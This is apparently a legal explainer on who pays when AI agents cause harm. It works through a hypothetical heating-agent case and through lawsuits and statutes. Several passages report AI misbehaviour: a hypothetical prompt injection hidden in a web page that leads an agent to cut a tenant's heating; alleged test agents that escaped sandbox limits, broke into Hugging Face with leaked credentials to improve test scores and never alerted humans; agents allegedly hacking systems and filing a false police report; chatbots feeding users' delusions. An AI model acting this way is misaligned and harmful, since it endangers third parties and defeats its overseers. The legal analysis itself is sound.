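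A defendant that pays more than its share can usually seek contribution, meaning reimbursement from the other defendants according to their shares. A developer that had paid $900,000 would seek $650,000 from the property company and, if reimbursed, end up no worse off than in a several-only state. But if the company is insolvent, the developer bears the full $900,000. Justia's *Joint and Several Liability in Personal Injury Lawsuits* describes the rule as shifting the risk that one party can't pay from the injured person to the other parties at fault.

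The usual justification for joint and several liability, according to the law firm Kennedys, is that leaving an innocent victim uncompensated is more unfair than making a slightly responsible defendant pay more than its share. Agent developers have good reason to object, because a successful developer may have thousands of small customers, many with little money or insurance, and would bear the risk that any of them can't pay. But under several-only liability that risk falls on people like the tenant, who had no say in which companies used the agent, whereas the developer can refuse to sell to uninsured customers.

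A company can be denied contribution even when the other company has the money to pay. Most states don't allow contribution after a settlement that leaves the other company's liability in place, according to Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer. In those states, a developer that settles with the tenant and wants some of its money back needs the settlement to release the property company too. Alabama allows almost no contribution unless the defendants have a valid indemnity agreement, in which one promises to cover the other's losses.

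Several-only liability creates a different problem for the tenant, who has to identify everyone at fault. If the agent had shut off the heating because a stranger had hidden instructions in a web page, the developer could ask the jury to assign much of the fault to that stranger. The tenant might never find the stranger, and would then lose that share of the damages.

### Who pays for the manager's mistake?

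The jury didn't give the manager a separate percentage because his carelessness counts as part of the company's 65%. Under *respondeat superior*, an employer is liable for wrongs that an employee commits within the scope of the job, even if the employer was careful, and the manager was trying to lower the company's energy bills. The tenant could sue him as well, but he is unlikely to have $650,000.

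The company's liability is less clear for the malicious manager, who froze the tenant out. Courts distinguish between a detour, which is a minor departure from the job, and a frolic, in which the employee abandons the job for purely personal purposes. Yao explains that the employer is no longer automatically liable once the employee goes on a frolic. The manager wanted a higher rent for the company, so the tenant could argue that the manager was still doing his job, though by criminal means. If he had been settling a private quarrel, the tenant would have to show that the company itself was careless, for instance by letting him control the boilers without oversight.

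An employer's automatic liability also doesn't normally extend to independent contractors. If the property company had hired an outside firm to run the building and let it decide how to do the work, that firm would usually be liable for its own mistakes and have its own percentage of the fault.

Current law doesn't treat the AI agent as an employee of the company. If it did, the company would have to pay for the shutdown without proof that anyone was careless. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, analyses these systems using agency law, the rules about people who act on behalf of others. But the standard definition he quotes requires the agent to consent to the arrangement, which software can't legally do. The tenant therefore has to prove that the company chose, set up or supervised the agent carelessly. Kolt warns that monitoring may not work well for systems that act at superhuman speed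 and scale, so a jury shouldn't assume that a more attentive manager would have caught every mistake.

If the injured person had been an employee of the property company, the developer might be the only defendant worth suing, because workers' compensation laws usually prevent employees from suing their employer for negligence.

### What moves the percentages

There is little case law on how to divide blame for harm done by an agent. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reported in October 2026 that there were few precedents and that a model's behaviour depends on both its developer and the customer who deploys it. For now, lawyers have to argue from older cases and from scholars' proposals. These suggest six considerations:

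- Who controlled the harmful step? The manager set the goal, but the agent chose to reach it by turning off the heating.
- Who knew about the danger? Each company had only half of the information needed to predict the injury.
- Did anyone modify the agent after the sale? Flipping a switch that the developer provided is a weak example of modification. Rewriting the software is a strong one.
- Who gave the agent its permissions? The property company connected it to the boilers and could have given it read-only access.
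- Who could have noticed the problem in time? A developer that hosts the agent may see that confirmations are off, but only someone near the building can check on the tenant.
- Who could have prevented the injury most cheaply? One programmer at the developer might add a minimum temperature for every customer at once.

Changing the facts of the heating case one at a time makes the effect of these considerations easier to see. The new percentages below are invented, and all that matters is whether they rise or fall.

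Suppose first that the manager had seen the better of the two heating warnings, with its option to keep confirmations on for heating alone, and had switched them all off anyway. The developer's share might fall from 25% to 10%, and the property company's might rise to 80%, because the failure-to-warn claim would be very weak and the manager would have knowingly turned down an easy precaution. The developer might still bear some responsibility because the tenant could argue that the agent should have had a minimum temperature.

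Now suppose the developer's own testers had repeatedly seen the agent turn off heating in occupied flats, and the developer had left this out of its system card. Its share might rise to 55%, with 37% for the property company and 8% for the tenant, because the company could hardly guard against a danger the developer had concealed. The tenant's share falls too, even though the tenant did nothing differently, because each share is measured against everyone else's fault. The tenant can now recover $920,000 instead of $900,000. In a state with a 50% threshold, the developer now owes up to $920,000 instead of $250,000. It might also owe punitive damages, as Tesla did.

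The original percentages already reflect the manager's decision to disable a safeguard, but the division of blame also depends on how the safeguard was disabled. If the agent had a locked minimum temperature and a technician at the property company got round it by feeding the agent false thermometer readings, most or all of the blame would shift to the company, much as it shifted away from the manufacturer in *Robinson* when someone removed the guards. If instead the manager had left confirmations on and the agent had turned off the heating without asking, that would be a plain malfunction, and the developer would probably bear most of the blame.

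### Giving both companies a reason to be careful

Economists want the division of liability to encourage precautions as well as to be fair. This is difficult when two companies can each prevent some of the harm. Herbosch builds his proposal for AI agents around this difficulty.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a building like the tenant's has a 2% chance each year of a $1,000,000 injury if no one takes precautions. The developer can add a minimum temperature for $1,000 per building per year. The property company can keep confirmations on for heating, which costs $3,000 in staff time.

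| Precautions | Yearly cost | Chance of injury | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | 2% | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Confirmations only | $3,000 | 1% | $10,000 | $13,000 |
| Minimum temperature only | $1,000 | 0.8% | $8,000 | $9,000 |
| Both | $4,000 | 0.2% | $2,000 | $6,000 |

The total cost is lowest if both companies take precautions. But if the developer always pays for the whole injury, the property company has no financial reason to spend $3,000, and the total cost is $9,000. If the property company always pays, the developer has no financial reason to add the minimum temperature, and the total cost is $13,000.

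Splitting every loss in fixed proportions may not work either, because each company would bear the full cost of its precaution and receive only part of the benefit. Once the minimum temperature is in place, confirmations cost the property company $3,000 and prevent another $6,000 of expected harm. If the company pays 65% of all losses, confirmations save it $3,900, so it will keep them on. If it pays only 40%, they save it $2,400, which is less than they cost, so it won't.

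Negligence law handles this better because a company can avoid liability by taking reasonable care. If the developer has added the minimum temperature but the property company has turned confirmations off, only the property company is careless. It faces the whole $8,000 of expected harm, so it will prefer to spend $3,000 on care. The developer has a similar incentive. But when both are careful, tenants bear the remaining $2,000 of expected harm, and they can do very little about it.

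Herbosch would therefore make the developer strictly liable unless the deployer made an informed and voluntary choice that caused the harm. The deployer would be liable only for negligence, but courts would expect more care from it the more it knew. In the example, the developer would pay the remaining $2,000 if both companies had been careful. The property company would still keep confirmations on if carelessness would make it pay for more than about 38% of the resulting harm.

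This seems the best of these arrangements for the tenant, though it has drawbacks. A court still has to decide what a reasonable deployer would have done, and the Learned Hand test doesn't require supervision that costs more than it saves. Herbosch also recognises that an agent may benefit many people who never pay for it, so a developer that has to pay for all the harm might withdraw a useful product. He suggests compulsory insurance or public subsidies to spread some of the cost.

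He is less willing to excuse a developer from liability because its customer was careless. He argues that doing so would give developers a reason to design agents that highlight the customer's negligence instead of making agents safer. For example, a developer could require confirmation before every trivial action so that the log would show that somebody had clicked "approve".

### Using the log to trace fault

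A jury needs evidence about who knew what and which step went wrong, and an agent may leave more of this evidence than a meat grinder does. In the heating case, for example, a log might show that the manager turned off confirmations at 10:04 p.m. and told the agent to cut energy costs at 10:06. It might also show that at 2:10 a.m. the agent opened the tenancy records, which showed that the flat was occupied, and at 2:11 it turned off the heating.

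Yao would ask four questions about this log. Did a person set an overall goal? Do the agent's steps connect that goal to the harmful act in an ordinary way? Was the act within the agent's stated abilities and permissions? Did the agent do something high-risk, such as an act that affects a third party, without asking for confirmation? In the heating case, the answer to all four is yes. The manager wanted lower bills, turning off the heating lowers them, the agent had access to the boiler, and nobody approved the shutdown.

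Because the agent was still pursuing the manager's goal, Yao would ask how much control the manager had over the method, as courts do with independent contractors. The manager chose the result and left the means to the agent, which counts in his favour. If the log had shown the agent pursuing an aim nobody gave it, Yao would call that a frolic, and the user would owe nothing while the developer would be strictly liable for a design defect.

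Responsibility is harder to divide when the user has turned off confirmations. Under Yao's "Reasonable Agent" standard, a developer should build an agent that asks before high-risk acts, shows how uncertain it is, checks that it is still doing what the user wants, and keeps tamper-evident records. A user who knowingly waives the confirmations may take on more of the fault, but only if the waiver is informed, specific and proportionate to the risk. The manager's waiver met none of these conditions, because he switched off every confirmation at once and nobody had told him what could happen. If he had seen the better warning, his waiver would have been far better informed, but still not specific to heating.

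Yao's scheme is good at separating the user's responsibility from everyone else's, but it is less helpful for dividing the rest. He often assigns liability to "the developer or deployer" together, and those are the two companies in dispute in the heating case. The comparison with contractors is also incomplete, because a human contractor who chooses a dangerous method can pay for the damage. An agent has no money, so a court needs a further reason to make the developer pay. Yao also acknowledges that users may get used to confirmation prompts.

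*Operational Agency*, by Mukherjee and Chang, relies more on evidence from inside the developer's business. They use the agent's goals as evidence of human intent, its predictions as evidence of what people could foresee, and its safeguards as evidence of how careful those people were. They then draw a graph that links each person or company to the agent, and mark each link heavy, moderate or light. In their example, a user who innocently asks for a market report gets a light link when the agent copies protected material to write it, while a user who deliberately tricks the agent into bypassing access restrictions gets a heavy one.

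In the heating case, the developer's link would probably be heavy if design documents showed that it trained the agent to save energy without regard to occupants. The property company might get a moderate link for connecting the boilers, and so might the manager for switching off a safeguard he didn't understand. If the log recorded that the agent predicted a dangerous temperature and carried on, *Operational Agency* would treat this as strong evidence that the developer should have known of the danger.

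That last inference goes too far if a court applies it automatically. A developer with millions of users can't read every log, and a warning that appears at 2:10 a.m. gives it a minute to act. Mukherjee and Chang would also hold developers responsible for risks that appear in the training data. Under that rule, a developer would have foreseen almost any danger that people have written about, because the data for a large language model includes much of the public internet. Similar warnings across many customers would be much better evidence, because a reasonable developer looks for patterns.

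The graph also doesn't produce percentages. Mukherjee and Chang apply it to an October 2023 accident in which a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi's software misread the collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. They argue persuasively that the software was defective, partly because a competitor, Waymo, had published a protocol under which its cars stop after a crash. But they focus on the link between Cruise and its software, and don't say how much of the harm the human driver should pay for. They also leave proof of causation and damages to the ordinary rules.

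Herbosch's approach depends less on the agent's individual steps. The most important records would show what the developer told the property company and what the company understood when it decided to rely on the agent. The four log entries don't contain this information, so a court would also need the sales material, the installation guide and a record of the notices on the manager's screen.

All three approaches can fail if records are missing, and one of the defendants usually controls those records. Yao would let courts presume that missing records were unfavorable to the party that controlled the logging, or require that party to disprove the claim against it. Herbosch would treat proper logging as part of reasonable care. Either rule would stop a developer from benefiting by recording nothing. Courts should still ask why a record is missing, because a property company may have had good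 privacy reasons for refusing to let the developer store its tenants' data.

### What a contract can and can't change

The developer and the property company can agree in advance to divide the cost differently. Software contracts commonly forbid certain uses, cap what one party can recover from the other, and include indemnities. An indemnity can move the whole loss to one wrongdoer, rather than sharing it between them as contribution does.

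Suppose the property company agreed to indemnify the developer against claims arising from any use that departs from the instructions, and the tenant collects $900,000 from the developer in a state with joint and several liability. The developer could otherwise recover only the company's $650,000 share, but under the indemnity it can try to recover the whole $900,000, including the $250,000 that reflects its own fault. Courts often require very clear wording before they make one company pay for another's negligence, so a vague clause might not cover that $250,000.

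A cap helps the developer when the tenant collects from the property company instead. The company would normally seek $250,000 in contribution from the developer. If the contract limits all the company's claims against the developer, including contribution, to one year's fees of $24,000, the company recovers only that amount and bears the other $876,000.

Neither clause reduces what the tenant can claim, because the tenant never signed the contract. A use restriction wouldn't reduce it either. If the terms had banned the agent from controlling heating in occupied buildings, the developer could argue that the property company broke the contract, and a jury might then raise the company's share of responsibility. But the ban would also help the tenant show that the developer foresaw the danger.

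When the customer is also the victim, a liability cap in the contract can limit the customer's own claim. Courts are more reluctant to enforce such a cap against a consumer who has suffered a bodily injury.

A developer may also have to indemnify its customer. In an example from Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer, a manufacturer must indemnify an innocent retailer that sold its defective product. Similarly, a shop that only resold the heating agent might be able to pass the whole cost back to the developer, even without an indemnity clause in their contract.

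In principle, contracts could also solve the incentive problem. A property company that had agreed to pay for every injury would save $8,000 a year in expected harm if the developer added the minimum temperature, so it should be willing to pay the extra $1,000. Ronald Coase argued that people who can negotiate freely and cheaply will reach an efficient result whoever is liable at the start. Herbosch doubts this works well for AI agents because their behaviour is hard to predict. A small property company that has never heard of the danger won't ask for protection against it. It will sign the standard terms, including the indemnity, and the developer will have less reason to add the minimum temperature than it would without the indemnity.

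A developer that hosts the agent could partly address this by offering a lower price or a higher cap to customers that leave confirmations on for heating. Customers would then have a reason to take the precaution even if they didn't understand the agent's failures in detail.

The indemnity protects the developer only if the property company can pay. If the company is insolvent, the developer still owes the tenant $900,000 under joint and several liability and can recover little or nothing. A cautious developer would ask the company for proof of insurance before letting an agent control tenants' heating.

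## What have lawsuits against AI companies shown so far?

No reported lawsuit appears to match the heating case, in which a customer misuses an agent and someone else gets hurt. The suits over deaths and injuries mostly concern chatbots, and the few suits over agents concern hacking or access to websites. Most of the rulings also came at an early stage, when a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a claim, so winning at that stage does not prove the allegations.

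### *Garcia* and the chatbot as a product

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google in a Florida federal court after her teenage son killed himself. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, she alleged that he began using Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters, shortly after he turned 14 in April 2023, and that his mental health declined severely soon afterwards.

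In May 2025 Judge Conway let most of the plaintiff's claims go ahead. She treated the app as a product only for claims that arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She reasoned that the alleged design defects had made the harmful conversations possible, even though the conversations may look like expression.

The judge also held that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty of care. As McWaters and Stubblefield explain, a company whose conduct foreseeably creates a risk it can control has a duty under Florida law to reduce that risk or make sure others are protected from it. Garcia alleged that the defendants knew the app was dangerous and released it too early. The judge also let the failure-to-warn claim proceed, although she did not have to decide what an adequate warning would have looked like or whether anyone would have heeded it.

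Character Technologies mainly argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred the suit as it has barred similar claims against other media. Judge Conway replied that she was "not prepared to hold" that a language model's output is speech. That left the question undecided, and the company could have raised the argument again later. On its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, the free-speech group FIRE calls her analysis cursory.

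An appeals court might have resolved the question, but defendants in federal court have no automatic right to appeal when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. Judge Conway denied a request for an early appeal in July 2025, and the parties settled in January 2026. Her ruling is therefore one trial judge's view, which other judges may follow or ignore. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, warns that early wins like this one may give plaintiffs false hope. That caution is reasonable, although the settlement suggests that an early win can help plaintiffs even without setting a precedent.

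### *Raine* and the misuse defence

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, killed himself in April 2025. That August his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to the encyclopedia article *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, told him about methods and dissuaded him from confiding in them. *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) includes claims for defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence.

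In November 2025 OpenAI answered that ChatGPT had not caused the death. According to ThePrint, the company argued that the chatbot told Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. These claims are also allegations, and no jury has weighed them.

OpenAI also pleaded that Adam's own "misuse" of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to his death. It cited its terms of use, which require users under 18 to have a parent's consent, forbid bypassing its safeguards or using ChatGPT for self-harm, and tell users not to rely on ChatGPT's output as their only source of truth.

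The heating developer would raise this same defence, and no court appears to have ruled on it in a chatbot case yet. California law makes it difficult, because a manufacturer that blames misuse must prove that the misuse was so extraordinary that it could not reasonably have foreseen it. A distressed teenager confiding in a chatbot is hardly extraordinary, and a company that writes a rule against self-harm has evidently thought about users who might harm themselves. The argument about safeguards is somewhat better for OpenAI, since a user who deliberately defeats a protection has done more than ignore a rule, but a jury would still want to know how easy the protection was to defeat. The terms are also weak as a contract, because minors can usually get out of contracts.

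OpenAI's argument about causation seems stronger. If Adam had been at serious risk for years and the chatbot repeatedly directed him to people who could help, a jury might doubt that a better design would have saved him. But the same record could help his parents, because the system detected the danger more than 100 times and could have done something other than continue the conversation each time. Tesla had a similar problem with its count of the driver's strikeouts.

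A decision may take a long time. In February 2026 Judge Murphy, in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), ordered California's courts to handle *Raine* together with several similar suits. The order only organises the cases, so McWaters and Stubblefield put too much weight on the proceeding's title when they read it as a sign that courts are embracing product liability claims against AI companies. Swift (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that there were about two dozen cases by July and that plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more.

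### Does Section 230 protect AI companies?

Section 230, a 1996 federal law, protects online services from liability as the publisher of information that someone else provided, so people generally can't sue a social media company over a user's defamatory post. A chatbot's developer has more trouble using this protection because its own model writes the answers.

Stan (2026) says in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that courts have already rejected Section 230 defences for chatbots. *Garcia* doesn't show this, because Character Technologies asked for dismissal under the First Amendment instead. No appeals court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's own output.

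The social media cases offer some guidance. In California, Meta argued that Section 230 barred a claim by a young woman, K.G.M., over the design of its platforms. Judge Kuhl (2026) rejected the motion in a *Minute Order*, saying that Meta was essentially reopening questions she had decided in 2023. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Instagram and YouTube negligent in how they designed and ran their platforms. If a design claim can succeed where users wrote the content, Section 230 should be less of an obstacle to a design claim against a company whose model wrote the content.

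A claim that gets past the statute can still fail. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* cites a federal court in New York that dismissed claims about addictive design because state law required a physical injury.

The free-speech and Section 230 defences should be weaker for developers of agents than for developers of chatbots. An agent that turns off a tenant's boiler is not expressing an idea or publishing anyone's information. A developer would have its best argument if the agent had followed instructions that a stranger hid in a web page, because someone else did provide that information. Even then, the tenant's complaint would be about the cold flat, not anything on the page.

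### When a chatbot's user harms someone else

Several chatbot suits involve a user who hurt another person, so they are closer to the heating case than *Raine* is. In December 2025, First County Bank sued OpenAI on behalf of the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, had killed her. According to Courthouse News, the bank alleges that ChatGPT "eagerly accepted every seed" of Soelberg's delusions and built them into a world of conspiracies against him.

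OpenAI asked Judge Seeborg to dismiss or pause a related federal suit over Soelberg because of the state cases, and he refused in April 2026. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* gives one of his reasons: failure to warn depends on the specific risks a company knew about, and the risk that a user will harm himself may differ from the risk that he will harm others.

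The ruling concerned only whether the two cases could run at once, but the distinction would matter greatly at trial. Evidence that OpenAI knew some users were suicidal would not by itself show that it knew some might kill a relative. Similarly, 500 complaints to the heating developer about agents wasting money would do little to prove that it knew an agent might endanger a tenant.

Another case concerns what OpenAI knew about one user. An anonymous woman sued in April 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had fed her ex-boyfriend's delusions and helped him plan violence. He had been arrested on felony charges involving bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. The complaint, Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), includes claims for defective design, failure to warn, and negligent entrustment, the rule about lending a dangerous thing to someone known to be unfit.

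The plaintiff and OpenAI disagree about when the company learned of the danger. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*, she says she reported the abuse and that OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but took no further action. OpenAI says it suspended the alleged stalker's account on April 8, when it first learned of the situation, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. She sued the next day. The judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account suspended and to give her lawyers the man's chat logs, but did not decide whether OpenAI was liable. The logs may show what the company could have noticed before April 8.

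OpenAI has a better defence where nobody reported the user. In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, it argues that it had no way of knowing the gunman's plans and owed nobody a warning that might have stopped him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A victim's widow says ChatGPT helped him plan the attack. In October 2026 she told the court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. If the judge rules on whether OpenAI owed a duty, the decision could be more useful to an agent's developer than *Garcia*, because it would concern harm to a third party.

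### Amazon, Perplexity and the customer's browser

The most important ruling on agents so far came from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, on August 4, 2026. Perplexity had released Comet, a web browser with an AI assistant that can shop for a customer. Amazon had told Perplexity that its AI products were not welcome in the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to label the assistant's visits in a way that would have let Amazon block them, and Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. A trial judge ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of the store while the case continued.

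The Ninth Circuit cancelled that order. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) attributes the result to the assistant's technical design. The assistant sent screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which sent back instructions, but only the customer's browser communicated with Amazon. The court concluded that the customer, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. It said the assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

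The heating developer can't rely on that sentence to argue that the manager turned off the heating and the agent was merely his tool. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court's statement that it did not address whether Perplexity could avoid liability "in other contexts, including tort claims". Hacking law punishes a person who intentionally gains access, so the court had to identify that person. Under tort law, several people can be responsible for one injury, and a toolmaker can be liable for a defective tool even when someone else was using it.

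The court also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary customers criminals for using an AI browser, a concern that has no equivalent in a damages claim against a developer. The appeal was about a temporary order, so the case has gone back to the trial court.

Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's post, expects courts to look more closely at how an agent's supplier helps its users. He thinks that at some point the supplier will do enough to count as the legally relevant actor, but nobody yet knows where that point is. An agent that runs entirely on the developer's servers and contacts other systems from there would be closer to that point than Comet was.

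### The Hugging Face intrusion

The next agent case involved no customer. On September 29, 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, sued OpenAI over its agents' intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) summarises the allegations. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of an internal research model without the filters that normally stop its models from attempting dangerous attacks. The agents were not supposed to have internet access, but they allegedly gained it by May 26 through a flaw in an internal software tool. OpenAI took the compromised tool offline on July 5 and restarted the tests on July 7. On July 10 and 11, according to the complaint, about 700 agents took part in breaking into Hugging Face using leaked credentials and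 a malicious dataset. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the agents were allegedly looking for data that would improve their test scores.

Much of this comes from OpenAI's own technical report and a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, so the facts may be less disputed than those in the chatbot cases. No court has made findings about them, though. An OpenAI spokesperson called the intrusion "a serious incident" and the lawsuit "completely without merit".

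LASST says OpenAI broke California's computer crime law. It is seeking an injunction, not damages, under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private plaintiffs sue over unlawful business practices. Hugging Face is not a party, so LASST has to show that it suffered an injury of its own. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other work to brief regulators and the public. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a medical association in 2023, but OpenAI will probably say that briefing people about AI incidents is LASST's purpose.

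LASST's harder task is to prove knowledge. The computer crime law covers anyone who "knowingly" accesses a system without permission or causes someone else to. California bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously, but LASST must still prove that OpenAI itself had the required knowledge. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports LASST's allegation that employees or officers had "actual knowledge" or were wilfully blind. LASST also cites METR's finding that the agents never tried to notify a human. That makes the agents look worse, but it helps OpenAI argue that its staff didn't know. The July timeline is better evidence for LASST, because OpenAI had found the compromised tool and restarted the tests only days before the intrusion.

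Perplexity's argument would not help OpenAI much. OpenAI's agents did not reach Hugging Face through a customer's browser, and nobody outside the company had given them their task. According to Techdirt, the Ninth Circuit requires a person to have done the accessing, and the difficulty is identifying that person. Here, OpenAI is the only candidate. California's state courts also don't have to follow the Ninth Circuit's interpretation of a California law.

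The case could establish that a company is responsible for what its agents do on a task it gave them, even when they use a method the company never wanted. That ruling might help the heating developer as much as the tenant. LASST argues that OpenAI is responsible as both developer and deployer, so a win would not necessarily show which role mattered. In the heating case, the property company gave the agent its task, so the developer would say that the ruling makes the property company responsible.

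### The complaint against five developers

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits filed a much broader complaint in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, is among their lawyers. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful:

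- letting AI systems improve themselves
- trying to build AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence
- deploying advanced AI despite a risk of catastrophe
- deploying AI that breaks into other people's computers
- deploying AI that can escape its developer's control

The nonprofits also rely on the Unfair Competition Law and argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with rights that everyone shares. They want a court to stop the companies from developing their most advanced models.

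Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* lists several incidents besides the one involving Hugging Face. It alleges that agents acting without human control tried to hack a digital library at the University of New Mexico, got into an Australian government health database, submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall to reach vote counts in Georgia. The complaint does not depend on a customer having misused an agent.

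It quotes the companies' own warnings at length. Altman said in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", and Anthropic told prospective investors in November 2026 that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Such statements are far more relevant here than in the tenant's case, because the nonprofits are suing over catastrophic risk. But these warnings do not show that building the technology is illegal, and the nonprofits will have to find a law that prohibits it.

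By November 13 no company had filed a response and no judge had ruled. The fourth and fifth practices matter most for ordinary injury claims. A ruling that it is unlawful to deploy an agent known to break into other systems might help a later victim argue that the developer was careless, but it would not settle what the developer owes when a customer has switched off a safeguard.

These suits can also affect companies before a court rules on them. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and in September it asked a judge to stop the company from developing new models without outside oversight. That request was still pending in mid-November. OpenAI had meanwhile paused training its most capable models, and its spokesperson said the company would not resume until it had added safeguards.

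### How far the chatbot rulings carry over

*Garcia* would help the tenant with two early obstacles. If an app that produces conversation can be a product for claims about its design, the argument for treating software that operates a boiler as one is at least as strong. The judge's reasoning about duty also fits a developer that hosts its agent, because it can control the risk after the sale. But a tenant outside Florida would be relying on a trial judge's early ruling on another state's law.

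Causation should be easier to prove against an agent's developer. In the chatbot cases, a person read the words, then did something terrible, so OpenAI can argue that the person's own decision or illness was the real cause. In the heating example, the agent itself turned off the heating. The developer would have to blame the manager's earlier and much less dramatic choice to stop the agent from asking.

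The user in *Raine* was also the victim, so his family must overcome the argument that he caused his own death. Nobody can accuse the tenant of misusing the agent. Even if OpenAI wins on misuse, the ruling might therefore rest partly on a victim's responsibility for himself. If OpenAI loses, the tenant can cite the case with more confidence, because a defence that fails against the person accused of misuse should be even weaker against a bystander.

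The chatbot cases are less helpful when an agent has caused a financial loss. A business owner has sued OpenAI over allegedly faulty legal guidance from ChatGPT, which also tried to sign a contract, according to Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance*. Robin Feldman, a law professor, says the core question in such suits is whether AI models are more like libraries or active advisers. Software that tries to sign a contract does more than a library. But without a bodily injury, the economic loss rule may be an obstacle for the owner, an issue that didn't arise in the suits over deaths.

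The largest gap is that none of these rulings decides when a developer may rely on the deployer, its business customer, to pass on a warning, or how a jury should divide the damages between them. A consumer who opens ChatGPT usually deals with OpenAI directly, with no property company in between to choose the settings, connect the equipment and train the staff.

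## How do statutes and pending bills change the rules?

Legislatures could settle the questions about developers and deployers that the chatbot rulings leave open. In the United States, California has a short statute in force, but the broader federal proposals are still bills or drafts. The European Union has gone much further with a new product liability directive, which applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026.

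### California removes one excuse

Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff, and it stops that defendant from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". In the heating case, neither the developer nor the property company could tell a California jury that the agent made its own decision and that nobody else is responsible.

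The statute still lets a defendant dispute causation and foreseeability, offer evidence that someone else was at fault, and raise any other affirmative defence (a reason to escape liability even if the plaintiff's allegations are true). So the developer could blame the manager, point to its own instruction to leave the confirmation step on, and argue that the property company knew the risks. The statute creates no duty to warn and gives the tenant no new claim.

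It's hard to say how much this changes. The developer can't argue that the agent acted alone, but it can use much of the same evidence to argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. The second argument fails if reasonable testing would have revealed the danger, whereas the first would have excused a developer that never tested anything.

Section 1714.46 may also help the tenant when a jury divides the damages. Each defendant in California owes only its own share of the damages for pain, so if a jury could assign 40% of the fault to the agent itself, the tenant would lose $160,000 of the $400,000 awarded for pain. Even without the section, judges would probably have refused to let a jury blame software, because software isn't a legal person, but the section gives them a simpler reason to refuse.

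### The EU treats software as a product

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 replaces the EU's 1985 product liability rules. Member states have to write it into national law by December 9, 2026. If a country misses that deadline, an injured person there generally can't enforce the directive itself against a private company. Products already on the market stay under the old rules, but an update that substantially modifies an agent counts as a new product, so most developers will soon fall under the new ones.

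The directive settles the dispute over whether an agent is a product. It covers software whether the customer installs it or uses it on the developer's servers, and it treats the developer as the manufacturer. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, which would protect a hobbyist who publishes a model, but usually not a company that makes money from one.

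A claimant has to prove damage, a defect and a causal link, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. There is no separate claim for failure to warn. Courts consider the product's presentation and instructions together with everything else that matters, including:

- its reasonably foreseeable use
- the effect of its ability to keep learning
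- the effect of other products that people can be expected to connect to it
- the safety rules that apply to it

The directive's recitals, which introduce an EU law and guide its interpretation, take positions on several points that American courts still debate. Under them, foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. Warnings can't by themselves make an otherwise defective product safe, a position close to comment l in the products Restatement. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Abungu argues that American courts should adopt a similar rule.

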